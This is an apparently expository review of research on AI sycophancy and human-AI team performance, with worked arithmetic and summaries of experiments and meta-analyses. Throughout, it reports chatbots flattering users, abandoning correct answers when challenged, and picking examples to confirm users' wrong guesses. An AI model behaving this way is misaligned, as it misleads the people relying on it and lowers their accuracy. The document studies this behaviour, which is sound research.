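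A developer who wants a model to work well with people therefore has to test both whether it resists bare opinions and whether it still accepts good information. The model should give a little weight to the restaurant owner's hunch that Saturday will be busy, and much more to her news that a coach party has cancelled. If it has learned to discount whatever she tells it, it will give the cancellation too little weight.

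### What the shift does to an estimate

None of these studies measured the effect on a pair's accuracy, but simple arithmetic shows what to expect. The numbers here are an illustration. Let u be the owner's estimate and a the estimate the assistant would give without knowing hers. If the assistant moves a share s of the way toward her, its reply is

reply = a + s(u − a)

She then moves a share w of the way from her own estimate toward the reply, where w is her weight of advice. Her final estimate is

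final = u + w(reply − u) = u + w(1 − s)(a − u)

The assistant's own view therefore has an effective weight of w(1 − s), which is a quarter when w and s are both one half.

Suppose that on a third Saturday she expects 130 guests, the chatbot alone would say 85, and 100 come:

| Chatbot's shift (s) | Reply | She averages (w = 0.5) | She copies (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 107.5 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 107.5 | 118.75 | 107.5 |
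| 1 | 130 | 130 | 130 |

If the chatbot doesn't shift its estimate, averaging it with her own leaves her off by 7.5 guests, which is better than the chatbot's error of 15. If the chatbot shifts halfway toward her estimate, averaging leaves her off by 18.75, which is worse than using the chatbot's original estimate. The chatbot's reply of 107.5 is already the average of their two original estimates, so averaging again gives her own estimate three-quarters of the weight. If she copied the sycophantic reply instead, she would weight the two original estimates equally and be off by 7.5.

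This shift can also mislead a researcher. If he compares the user's final estimate with the reply she saw, he will find a weight of advice of 0.5 and conclude that she considered the chatbot's advice fairly. If he uses the chatbot's solo estimate instead, the weight falls to 0.25, and he may blame her for being stubborn.

A single Saturday can't show whether the shift hurts in the long run, which depends on who is the better forecaster. The next table gives the spread of the final error when the owner's own errors have a spread of 10 guests, the chatbot's are independent of hers, and neither is biased:

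| Chatbot's shift (s) | Chatbot's spread 5: she averages | Chatbot's spread 5: she copies | Chatbot's spread 20: she averages | Chatbot's spread 20: she copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the chatbot is the weaker forecaster, shifting its answer toward the user's estimate protects her from trusting it too much. When it is the stronger one, any shift hurts her if she averages its answer with her own, but a shift of 0.2 helps if she copies its answer, because it gives her estimate exactly the weight it deserves. Even a shift justified by the evidence can therefore make the pair worse. It improves the chatbot's reply, but if she then averages that reply with the same estimate, her error grows from 5.6 to 6.3.

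Dividing the Pander Score by 100 gives a rough idea of realistic values for s, though the score applies to confidence in a claim rather than numbers of guests. No flagship model reached 0.5 in conversation, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.2 exceeded it under instructions.

If the owner knows how far the chatbot shifts, she can undo it:

a = (reply − s × u) / (1 − s)

With s at 0.5 and a reply of 107.5, this gives (107.5 − 65) / 0.5 = 85, the chatbot's original estimate. The correction becomes more sensitive to small changes in the reply as s approaches 1. At 0.9 the reply would be 125.5, and rounding it down to 125 or up to 126 would lead her to infer an original estimate of 80 or 90. At 1 the formula divides by zero, and she can't recover the chatbot's estimate because the reply only repeats her own.

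She would also have trouble with a chatbot that shifts unpredictably. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an assistant that pulls its reports toward what the user believes. It distinguishes how often the assistant does this from how far it moves on average. A chatbot that echoes her completely half of the time has the same average shift as one that always moves halfway toward her guess. But on Saturdays like the third, an owner who averages her guess with the chatbot's would be off by 7.5 guests half of the time and by 30 the other half. Her mean squared error would be about a third higher than with the steady shift, and she couldn't correct for the echoes without knowing which replies they were.

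### What it does to a choice

On a yes-or-no question, the assistant either keeps its answer or switches to the user's. In the 100-question example, the person scored 60 alone and the model scored 70. The person followed the model on 80 percent of the 25 questions that only the model got right (d1) and on 30 percent of the 15 that only the person got right (d0), so the pair scored 75.5.

Now suppose the model gives in on a share g of their disagreements, chosen at random, and the person keeps their own answer whenever it does. Then

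pair = person alone + (1 − g)(m × d1 − p × d0)

where m and p are again the 25 questions and the 15. If g is one half, the improvement over the person alone falls from 15.5 points to 7.75, and the pair scores 67.75. The person is as good a judge of advice as before, but the pair has gone from beating the model to scoring below it. For these numbers, the pair loses its lead over the model once the model gives in on more than about 35 percent of disagreements.

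Giving in helps when the model is wrong. On the 15 questions where it was wrong, the person used to lose 4.5 points by following it and now loses only 2.25. But the pair also loses 10 of the 20 points it had gained from the model's right answers. If the model gave in on half of the 15 questions where it was wrong and held firm on all 25 where it was right, the pair would score 77.75, more than with a model that never yields. Even giving in at random helps a person who judges advice poorly. The one in the earlier example, who followed the model on 5 of the 25 questions where it was right and all 15 where it was wrong, would go from 50 points to 55.

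The effect of an assistant's deference on the pair's judgments depends on whether the assistant changes its answer more readily when it is wrong. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma switched less often when it was more confident, and its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. This is better than switching at random. But Gemma also switched in response to advisers with no information, and a user's false objection might work just as well.

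Knowing about the bias helps less here than it does with estimates. If each question has two options, the person and an independent model agree on 60 of the 100 questions, and 45 of those shared answers (75 percent) are right. If the model gives in on half of the disagreements, they appear to agree on 80 questions, and the person is right on 66 percent of those. With a model that always gives in, they appear to agree on all 100, and the person is right on 60 percent, the same as without a model. A person who knows this can learn to trust agreement less, but can't tell from the answers which of the 80 agreements are real, and so can't recover the advice the model withheld.

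### Teams made only of models

If models tend to accommodate whoever they are talking to, they may also accommodate each other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* had four language models discuss each task for four rounds and used the majority of their final answers as the team's answer. In some tasks, the team ranked items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea, and one member had the experts' reasoning beforehand. Each ranking's score was its total distance from the experts' ranking, so lower is better.

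Even when the researchers told the team who the informed member was and urged the others to adopt that member's ranking, the team's error was 25.4 on the moon task, compared with 14.8 for the informed member alone. On the sea task, the errors were 30.6 and 20.0. Teams in which all four members had the information did about as well as one informed member, so the extra error came from one member knowing more than the rest, not from discussion itself.

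Transcripts suggest that the expert's knowledge was lost through compromise. Uninformed members often proposed a position between the expert's and their own, such as moving a heater up to eighth place after the expert had explained why it belonged lower. On the moon task and on a task about choosing a student president, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert, and teams whose members deferred more did better. Teams also did worse relative to their expert as they grew from two members to eight. These are correlations, and the link with compromise was not statistically reliable on the sea task. The rankings came from small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

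The researchers ran the same kind of discussion with stronger models on five sets of test questions. Here the expert was whichever model did best on the question at hand. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Selection ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
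| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper reports losses of 6.3 to 41.1 percent, which measure how far teams fell below the selection ceiling when nobody had named the expert. The abstract describes losses of up to 41.1 percent against the expert even when the team knew who it was, but the results don't support that wording. Teams that weren't told who the expert was scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four tests and 10.5 points below it on the fifth. When the researchers named the expert, teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests but still fell short of the ceiling. Naming the expert helped a lot because it usually pointed to a model that had the right answer, and no real team would get such a hint on every question.

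When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the team's result was barely worse, though there were only three runs per condition. Compromise may have helped here, because blending the members' rankings can dilute a saboteur's bad ranking as well as an expert's good one.

The researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable may cause the compromising, but they did not test this by comparing trained assistants with the base models they were built from. The voting rule is a simpler explanation for part of both results. Even in a team of models that rarely compromise, three members can outvote one, whether that one is the expert or the saboteur.

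## Experiments that vary how sycophantic the assistant is

To test whether sycophancy makes people's judgments worse, researchers can give some people a more agreeable chatbot than others and compare the scores of their final answers. To learn how sycophancy affects synergy, they would also need the scores of the person and the model working alone. None of the experiments described here measured all three scores while varying sycophancy.

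Their results also look contradictory at first. In the largest experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more accurate, but in one of the smallest, people got almost none of the benefit from a sycophantic chatbot that they got from a franker one.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of thirty. Many were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, but seven had a right answer. In one of the seven, a Red Bag holds 60 percent red marbles and a Blue Bag holds 40 percent. The Blue Bag is twice as likely to be picked, and a red marble is drawn from the picked bag. Participants estimated the chance that the marble came from the Red Bag. The right answer is 43 percent.

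Participants first said which way they were leaning. On about a third of the decisions, they then gave their final answer straight away. On the others, they chatted for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots before answering. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The standard chatbot had instructions meant to make it behave like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

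The table gives the main results. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations, and the last three rows show changes from having no chatbot:

| | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the answers of people leaning opposite ways | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
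| Error on the seven tasks with a right answer | – | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | – | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty about the other 23 decisions | – | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The standard chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the decisions of people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version removed most of this convergence, but it didn't push decisions further apart than they were without one.

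Few experts expected this result. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged this answer by raising the subject of sycophancy before asking for the prediction.

Answers can converge without judgment improving. Two people with different tastes have no reason to give a stranger the same amount, and a conversation can also bring answers closer together by making them more random. Part of the 0.22 convergence comes from three decisions with only two options, where random switching has a large effect. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of people's certainty, the convergence fell to 0.14.

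The seven tasks with a right answer are better evidence, and on those tasks the standard chatbot reduced people's errors. It is unclear whether the extra sycophancy reduced people's accuracy. In the simple comparison, the more sycophantic chatbot helped almost as much as the standard one. After the adjustment, its benefit was about a third as large and no longer statistically reliable, but the difference between the two chatbots wasn't statistically reliable either.

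The more sycophantic chatbot had a clearer effect on confidence. On the 23 decisions without a right answer, people felt surer of their choice after talking to it than after talking to the standard chatbot. It also polarised people's confidence. Those who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how confident they were in their own side than with no chatbot, although their decisions stayed about as far apart as before.

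In the terms used for pairs, the standard chatbot produced augmentation, because people did better with it than without it. The experiment can't show synergy, because nobody measured how well the chatbot would do alone. A recent language model can probably solve problems like the one with the marbles by itself. If the chatbot alone would have got most of the tasks right, a reduction in error of 0.12 standard deviations would be a small part of the possible improvement. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, but they rated the replies for sycophancy, not accuracy.

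### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users know that chatbots flatter them and correct for it. The chatbot forms its own estimate, then slants it in the direction the user is leaning. The user subtracts the slant they expect and averages the result with their own view.

Suppose the owners of two similar restaurants expect 140 and 100 guests, and the chatbot's own estimate for both is 120. Each owner gives half the weight to the corrected reply:

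| Slant added | Slant expected | Replies | Replies after correction | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 130 and 110 | 120 and 120 | 130 and 110 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 140 and 100 | 130 and 110 | 135 and 105 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 150 and 90 | 140 and 100 | 140 and 100 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 130 and 110 | 130 and 110 | 135 and 105 | 30 |

In general, if b is the slant, e the slant users expect, G the original gap and w the weight they give the corrected reply, then

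change in gap = w × (2(b − e) − G)

When users expect exactly the slant they get, b and e cancel, and the gap shrinks by the same amount however sycophantic the chatbot is. Extra sycophancy matters only when it exceeds what people are used to, as in the second and third rows, or when they are naive about it, as in the last row.

Some of the data fit this account. Among participants who used AI at least weekly, the standard chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 among those who used it less often. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery. But they may also trust chatbots more, or be better at getting useful information out of them, and either would produce the same pattern.

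The model also makes an assumption that favors the chatbot, which is that its slant is a fixed number of guests. The reply therefore always contains the whole of the chatbot's own estimate, and a user who knows the slant can recover it. If the chatbot moved all the way to the user's estimate, the user couldn't recover the chatbot's own. The transcripts suggest that information was lost in this experiment too. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer checkable facts than the standard one, and it gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. A user who discounts the chatbot's praise still can't work out the facts it left out.

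### Novices with a wrong idea

The strongest evidence that sycophancy harms performance comes from an experiment in which most users needed correcting. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates new to machine learning to repair two programs that trained simple prediction models, one to predict which people had high incomes and the other to rate wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as badly unbalanced data or a setting that kept the model too simple.

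Each student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots worked in two stages:

1. One language model, which had the solutions, read the student's message and listed any misconceptions in it.
2. A second model received this list, the conversation and the code, and wrote the reply. In the sycophantic version it also had instructions to support the student's beliefs. In the other version it had no such instructions, and it tended to correct the misconceptions on the list.

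Before the experiment, Bo's team had another language model compare the accuracy of the two chatbots' answers. On 80 questions that contained a misconception, it rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68 percent of the time and the sycophantic one more accurate 23 percent of the time. On 80 open questions, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The two chatbots also did about equally well on standard computer science questions, so the instructions had not made the sycophantic one generally less capable.

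The researchers scored each repaired program with F1, which balances finding the right cases against raising false alarms, on a scale from 0 percent for the untouched program to 100 percent for the fully repaired one. Students averaged 49 percent with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. They also followed bad advice far more often with the sycophantic chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them.

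This effect is large, but the test was narrow. The less sycophantic chatbot received a list of what the student had got wrong, which made it more like a tutor with the answer key than an ordinary chatbot. The students also had to write down their own theories about the errors first, and the researchers encouraged them to start from these. In pilot sessions, people had asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots had then behaved much alike. So the experiment shows what can happen when someone brings a mistaken idea to the chatbot, but not how often people do this in ordinary use.

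Bo and colleagues also had no group of students working without a chatbot. The untouched program scores zero on their scale, and students working alone might have reached 20 percent or made the program worse. So we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot harmed the students or just failed to help them. There is also no score for the model alone, but it would mean little because the system had access to the solutions.

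*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) used a task closer to those in small-group research. Sixty people ranked items for a survival scenario, first alone and then after talking to an AI assistant. When the assistant's replies included users' mistakes, its feedback was worse and so were the users' final rankings. Participants received training in writing prompts, which for some covered sycophancy in particular, but the researchers conclude that such training may not be enough. The experiment varied the training and not the assistant, so it can't show how the same people would have done with a less sycophantic assistant.

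### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false, by picking evidence that fits what the person already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

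The 557 participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a set of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The experiment varied how the chatbot chose the next set. If someone had guessed "up by two", the set 8, 10, 12 would fit both the guess and the real rule, so it couldn't show that the guess was wrong. The set 2, 8, 14 would show this, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

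| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guess, and both groups became more confident. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. Most still failed, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers.

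Praise was not the main problem. A fifth group used a chatbot that had instructions to validate their thinking enthusiastically but none about choosing numbers, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. Contradiction did not reliably help, because the difference between 14.1 and 8.4 percent could be chance. The random sets helped most, and they were the only ones that didn't depend on what the person had said.

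Batista and Griffiths prove that evidence of this kind can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't realise how the chatbot chose it. A simplified version of the puzzle shows why. The rule is either "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and people think each is equally likely. The first rule is the true one, and a tenth of the sets it produces happen to go up by two.

If the chatbot picks sets at random from the true rule, the first set will rule out "up by two" for nine people in ten. If it picks sets to fit each person's guess, everyone who guessed "up by two" will see a set that goes up by two. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the wrong answer rises from 50 to 91 percent, and a second such set raises it to 99 percent.

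Meanwhile, people who guessed "even numbers" see sets drawn from the true rule, and most of them correctly reject "up by two". If half of people start with each guess, the average belief in "up by two" is still exactly 50 percent after the first set, so the group has learned nothing, although nearly all of its members are now surer of their first guess.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot and no score for the model alone, because the chatbot's job was to supply examples, not to solve the puzzle. Dropout could also bias the comparison, since 16 percent of people given random sets gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose sets fitted their guess. If the people who left were the most confused, those who stayed would look better than the whole group.

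### Accuracy and approval

People who can tell when a chatbot is merely agreeing with them can stop using it or discount what it says, but the students repairing programs mostly couldn't tell. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) looked more closely at the relation between accuracy and users' opinions, using four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. A baseline version had no special instructions. A "soft" sycophantic version was supportive but could gently point out mistakes, and a "hard" one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

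The researchers first tested the models without human participants, on general-knowledge questions and then on questions where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answer. After that, 200 people discussed three policy topics with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people wrote two emails, revised them using feedback from one of the versions, and received a quality score from 0 to 5 before and after. The ratings in the table show how far each version scored above the objective one:

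| Version | Right, no challenge | Right, after challenges | Respect | Satisfaction | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how well they kept to correct answers when a user disagreed. People rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and about half a point below the baseline for trust. The two sycophantic versions were much less accurate than the baseline under pressure, and people did not approve of them more.

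The accuracy scores come from factual tests, while the ratings come from conversations about policy that had no right answer, so the results don't show that people preferred a chatbot that gave them wrong answers. Naveed and Fain say that their design can't connect the two directly. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so the objective version may have seemed cold as well as disagreeable. The test under pressure has the same weakness as the Pander Score, in that a chatbot could do well on it by never changing its answer.

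The email study comes closest to measuring how sycophancy affects a person's work. Emails improved on average with all four versions, and their final quality did not differ reliably between versions. One possible reason is that advice on grammar or a missing detail is useful however politely it is given. The emails were also short and fairly easy, and a language model graded them, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It had no group that revised without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from writing a second draft.

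Two larger projects measured attitudes and intentions instead of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves 2 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a reply agreeing with the forum, and were 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

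In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, and the differences were about 1 point and half a point. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 people.

These experiments had no group without AI. When people read about a dispute, one reply took their side and the other took the opposite side, so the difference in results combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people with the sycophantic chatbot were no more inclined to blame the other person than those with the neutral one.

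The second project is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on chatbot conversations about four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme and certain views and a higher opinion of their own intelligence. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the shifts in attitudes came from chatbots explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite, and that standard models had no such effect. The topics have no agreed answers, so a more extreme view isn't necessarily less accurate.

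Across these studies, people seem to prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one, but standard chatbots are already agreeable enough for them. In the conflict experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than the non-sycophantic ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But the participants who made economic decisions found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one, which fits the ratings of the four versions of GPT-5.4 mini.

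### Why the results differ

The results conflict less when we consider what each experiment compared. The 24 students did much worse with a sycophantic chatbot than with a frank and well-informed one. The 1,510 people making decisions did somewhat better with a sycophantic chatbot than with none. The same chatbot could produce both results, because it can leave out half of the information it has and still tell its user something new.

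It also matters how often the user starts out wrong. In the 100-question example, the person gets 60 questions right alone and 75.5 with an independent model. If the model always gives in, the person keeps every first answer:

| Questions in the experiment | Right with an independent model | Right with a model that always gives in | Effect of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 40 the person gets wrong alone | 50% | 0% | −50 points |
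| All 100 | 75.5% | 60% | −15.5 points |
| Only the 60 the person gets right alone | 92.5% | 100% | +7.5 points |

An experiment that uses only questions people get wrong will therefore show much more harm from sycophancy than one that uses a normal mixture. The machine-learning experiment was close to the first row, because it recruited novices and steered them toward their own theories. The number puzzle was also close to the first row, because its opening set of 2, 4, 6 tends to lead people to a wrong guess. The economic decisions were probably closer to the second row. The larger figure may be realistic for novices, but an agreeable assistant does less harm to an expert who is usually right.

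How sycophantic the chatbots were is also part of the explanation. In the economic experiment, the standard chatbot ranked above about three-quarters of the 102 other models in sycophancy, and the more sycophantic chatbot ranked above all of them. In other experiments, the chatbots that reduced accuracy most also had instructions to agree, which ordinary products lack. But the degree of sycophancy can't explain everything, since the ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle did as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

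That result makes more sense if the effect of sycophancy depends on how much information the reply still contains. A chatbot that praises a user's reasoning can still tell them the correct tax bill. In the economic experiment, people on opposite sides moved closer together when the standard chatbot mentioned more facts and, on tasks with a right answer, when it gave a number close to that answer. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the puzzle result. There, the chatbot contributed only a set of numbers, and when it chose them to match the person's guess, the person could learn almost nothing from the reply.

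How much of a possible synergy people lose in this way remains unmeasured. The table shows which scores each experiment had, leaving out those that measured only attitudes:

| Experiment | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, seven tasks | error without a chatbot | none | error with each chatbot |
| Bo and colleagues | none | none | repaired program |
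| Batista and Griffiths | none | none | final guess at the rule |
| Naveed and Fain, emails | first draft | none | final draft |

For many tasks, researchers could easily get the missing score for the model alone by giving it the same questions without any sign of what the user thinks. They could then see whether a person and the assistant together do better than the model alone at one level of sycophancy but worse at another. They would need to score the questions people first got right separately from those they first got wrong, because an assistant that leads people to keep right answers as often as wrong ones would otherwise seem to have no effect.

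## Pooled evidence on pairs against their better member

Outside research on sycophancy, many experiments have scored the person, the model and the pair on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled such experiments in their 2024 review and again in *AutoAnalysis*, released in October 2026.

The experiments score people in different units, so both meta-analyses convert the results to Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference. It is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If that standard deviation is 10 points and pairs average 3 points below the model, g is about −0.3. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

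### The 2024 review

The first review, by Vaccaro's team, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The team took 370 effect sizes from 106 qualifying experiments, reported in 74 papers. Most of the systems were classifiers and other predictive models rather than generative AI. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the experimenters had arranged the answers in advance instead of using a working AI.

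On average, pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever member did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the terms used for small groups, pairs typically showed augmentation but not strong synergy.

The review has no figure for weak synergy, but it found that pairs beat their worse member by an average of 1.14. A pair that is 0.23 below its better member and 1.14 above its worse member is about 0.46 above the midpoint between them. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from separate calculations, but it suggests that pairs usually beat the average of their two members.

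Results varied widely around the average. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results is due to real differences between experiments rather than the luck of who took part, was 97.7 percent for the comparison with the better member. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Among the 315 results from decision tasks scored on accuracy, the pair beat its better member in 140, or 44 percent. Some of those wins are luck, but strong synergy is not rare. A hospital can't use the average to predict how its own doctors will do with its own system.

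### Fake hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate a loss with the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, where the AI alone was 73 percent accurate, the pair 69 percent and the person alone 55 percent. The setting was artificial. In the original paper, Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the AI was a mock-up that the researchers set to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks, or 22 of 30 overall. They told participants that it was 90 percent accurate.

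Each group had about 25 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One group saw the AI's answers. Another saw the answers plus warnings on the ten difficult reviews that stated how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. Only the group with warnings did reliably better than people working alone, by about 14 points, so the 69 percent seems to be that group's score. Warnings also produced the synergy in the bird task from the same paper.

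People could have scored much higher by acting on the warnings alone, without reading any reviews. There were only two options, so doing the opposite of the AI where it was right 20 percent of the time would have got 4 out of 5 reviews right. Doing the opposite on the very short reviews would have got 3 out of 5, and following the AI on the rest would have got 19 out of 20, for a total of 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. But the warnings did not reliably improve people's accuracy on the ten difficult reviews. People improved on the ordinary ones, where they followed the AI more often. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to overrule it.

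### Which member is stronger

In the 2024 review, the result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The type of task also mattered. The figures in the table are values of g, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Results | Number | Pair against person alone | Pair against better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
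| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| – yes-or-no answers | 132 | 0.56 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) |
| – several categories | 180 | 0.70 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) |
| – numbers | 24 | 0.91 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

In the first two rows, people gained from the AI, and they gained more from a stronger AI, which also set a higher standard for the pair to beat. When the person is the better member, beating the person alone already counts as strong synergy, so the two columns measure nearly the same thing. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the first two rows can be explained without it.

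The overall figure of −0.23 depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run. The AI was the better member in about two-thirds of the results. If the human had been the better member in half of them, the average would have been close to zero.

Creation tasks have an open-ended answer, such as a written summary. Relative to their better member, pairs did reliably better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but their gain of 0.19 over the better member on creation tasks could still be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the review, lists summarising social media posts among the tasks where pairs often beat both members. But in one summarising experiment that the review describes, people who edited an AI's summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

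Judgment tasks fall under decision tasks, which include numerical estimates. On numerical estimates, pairs did worse than their better member (g = −0.81), even though averaging two estimates can cancel errors. Their g against the AI alone was almost the same (−0.77), so the AI was probably the better member in nearly all of these experiments. The −0.81 comes from only 24 results, so a few papers could account for much of it.

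### Keeping the final say

The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review. This alone can make a pair less accurate than a strong model, because each time the person overrules the model, they replace an answer that is usually right.

In the earlier example of a model that scores 90 and a person who scores 60, only the model is right on 35 questions and only the person is right on 5. If the person overrules the model on 10 of these 40 questions, chosen at random, they will on average change 8.75 right answers to wrong ones and correct 1.25 wrong ones, so the pair will score 82.5. Deferring too much to the model can't by itself cause such a loss, because someone who always copied the model would score 90.

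People seem to overrule good advice often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten datasets and found that when people had already answered and the AI gave a different, correct answer, they switched only 34 percent of the time. When a second person independently judged the same question to break the tie, that person agreed with the correct AI 71 percent of the time. The AI's answers were therefore not especially hard to believe for someone with no earlier answer to defend. That 34 percent rate is also below the 40 percent that the person in the earlier 100-question example needs just to match the model.

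*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds a similar pattern for language models, using a mathematical model in which people double-count evidence they share with the AI. GPT-4o falls in the region where the AI alone beats the pair, while the weaker Llama 3.1 8B sits on the border between that region and synergy. In a simulation, adjusting how much the person trusted the AI recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

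### Generative AI in 420 papers

For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to carry out a review and repeat the search as new papers appear. GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, judged 420 papers eligible and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

The newer review's inclusion rules differ from those of the 2024 review. The AI must be generative, which excludes classifiers and mock-ups like the one in the fake-review experiment. Papers must be peer-reviewed and report scores for people alone and for pairs, but they no longer have to report scores for the AI alone. The two reviews share almost no experiments.

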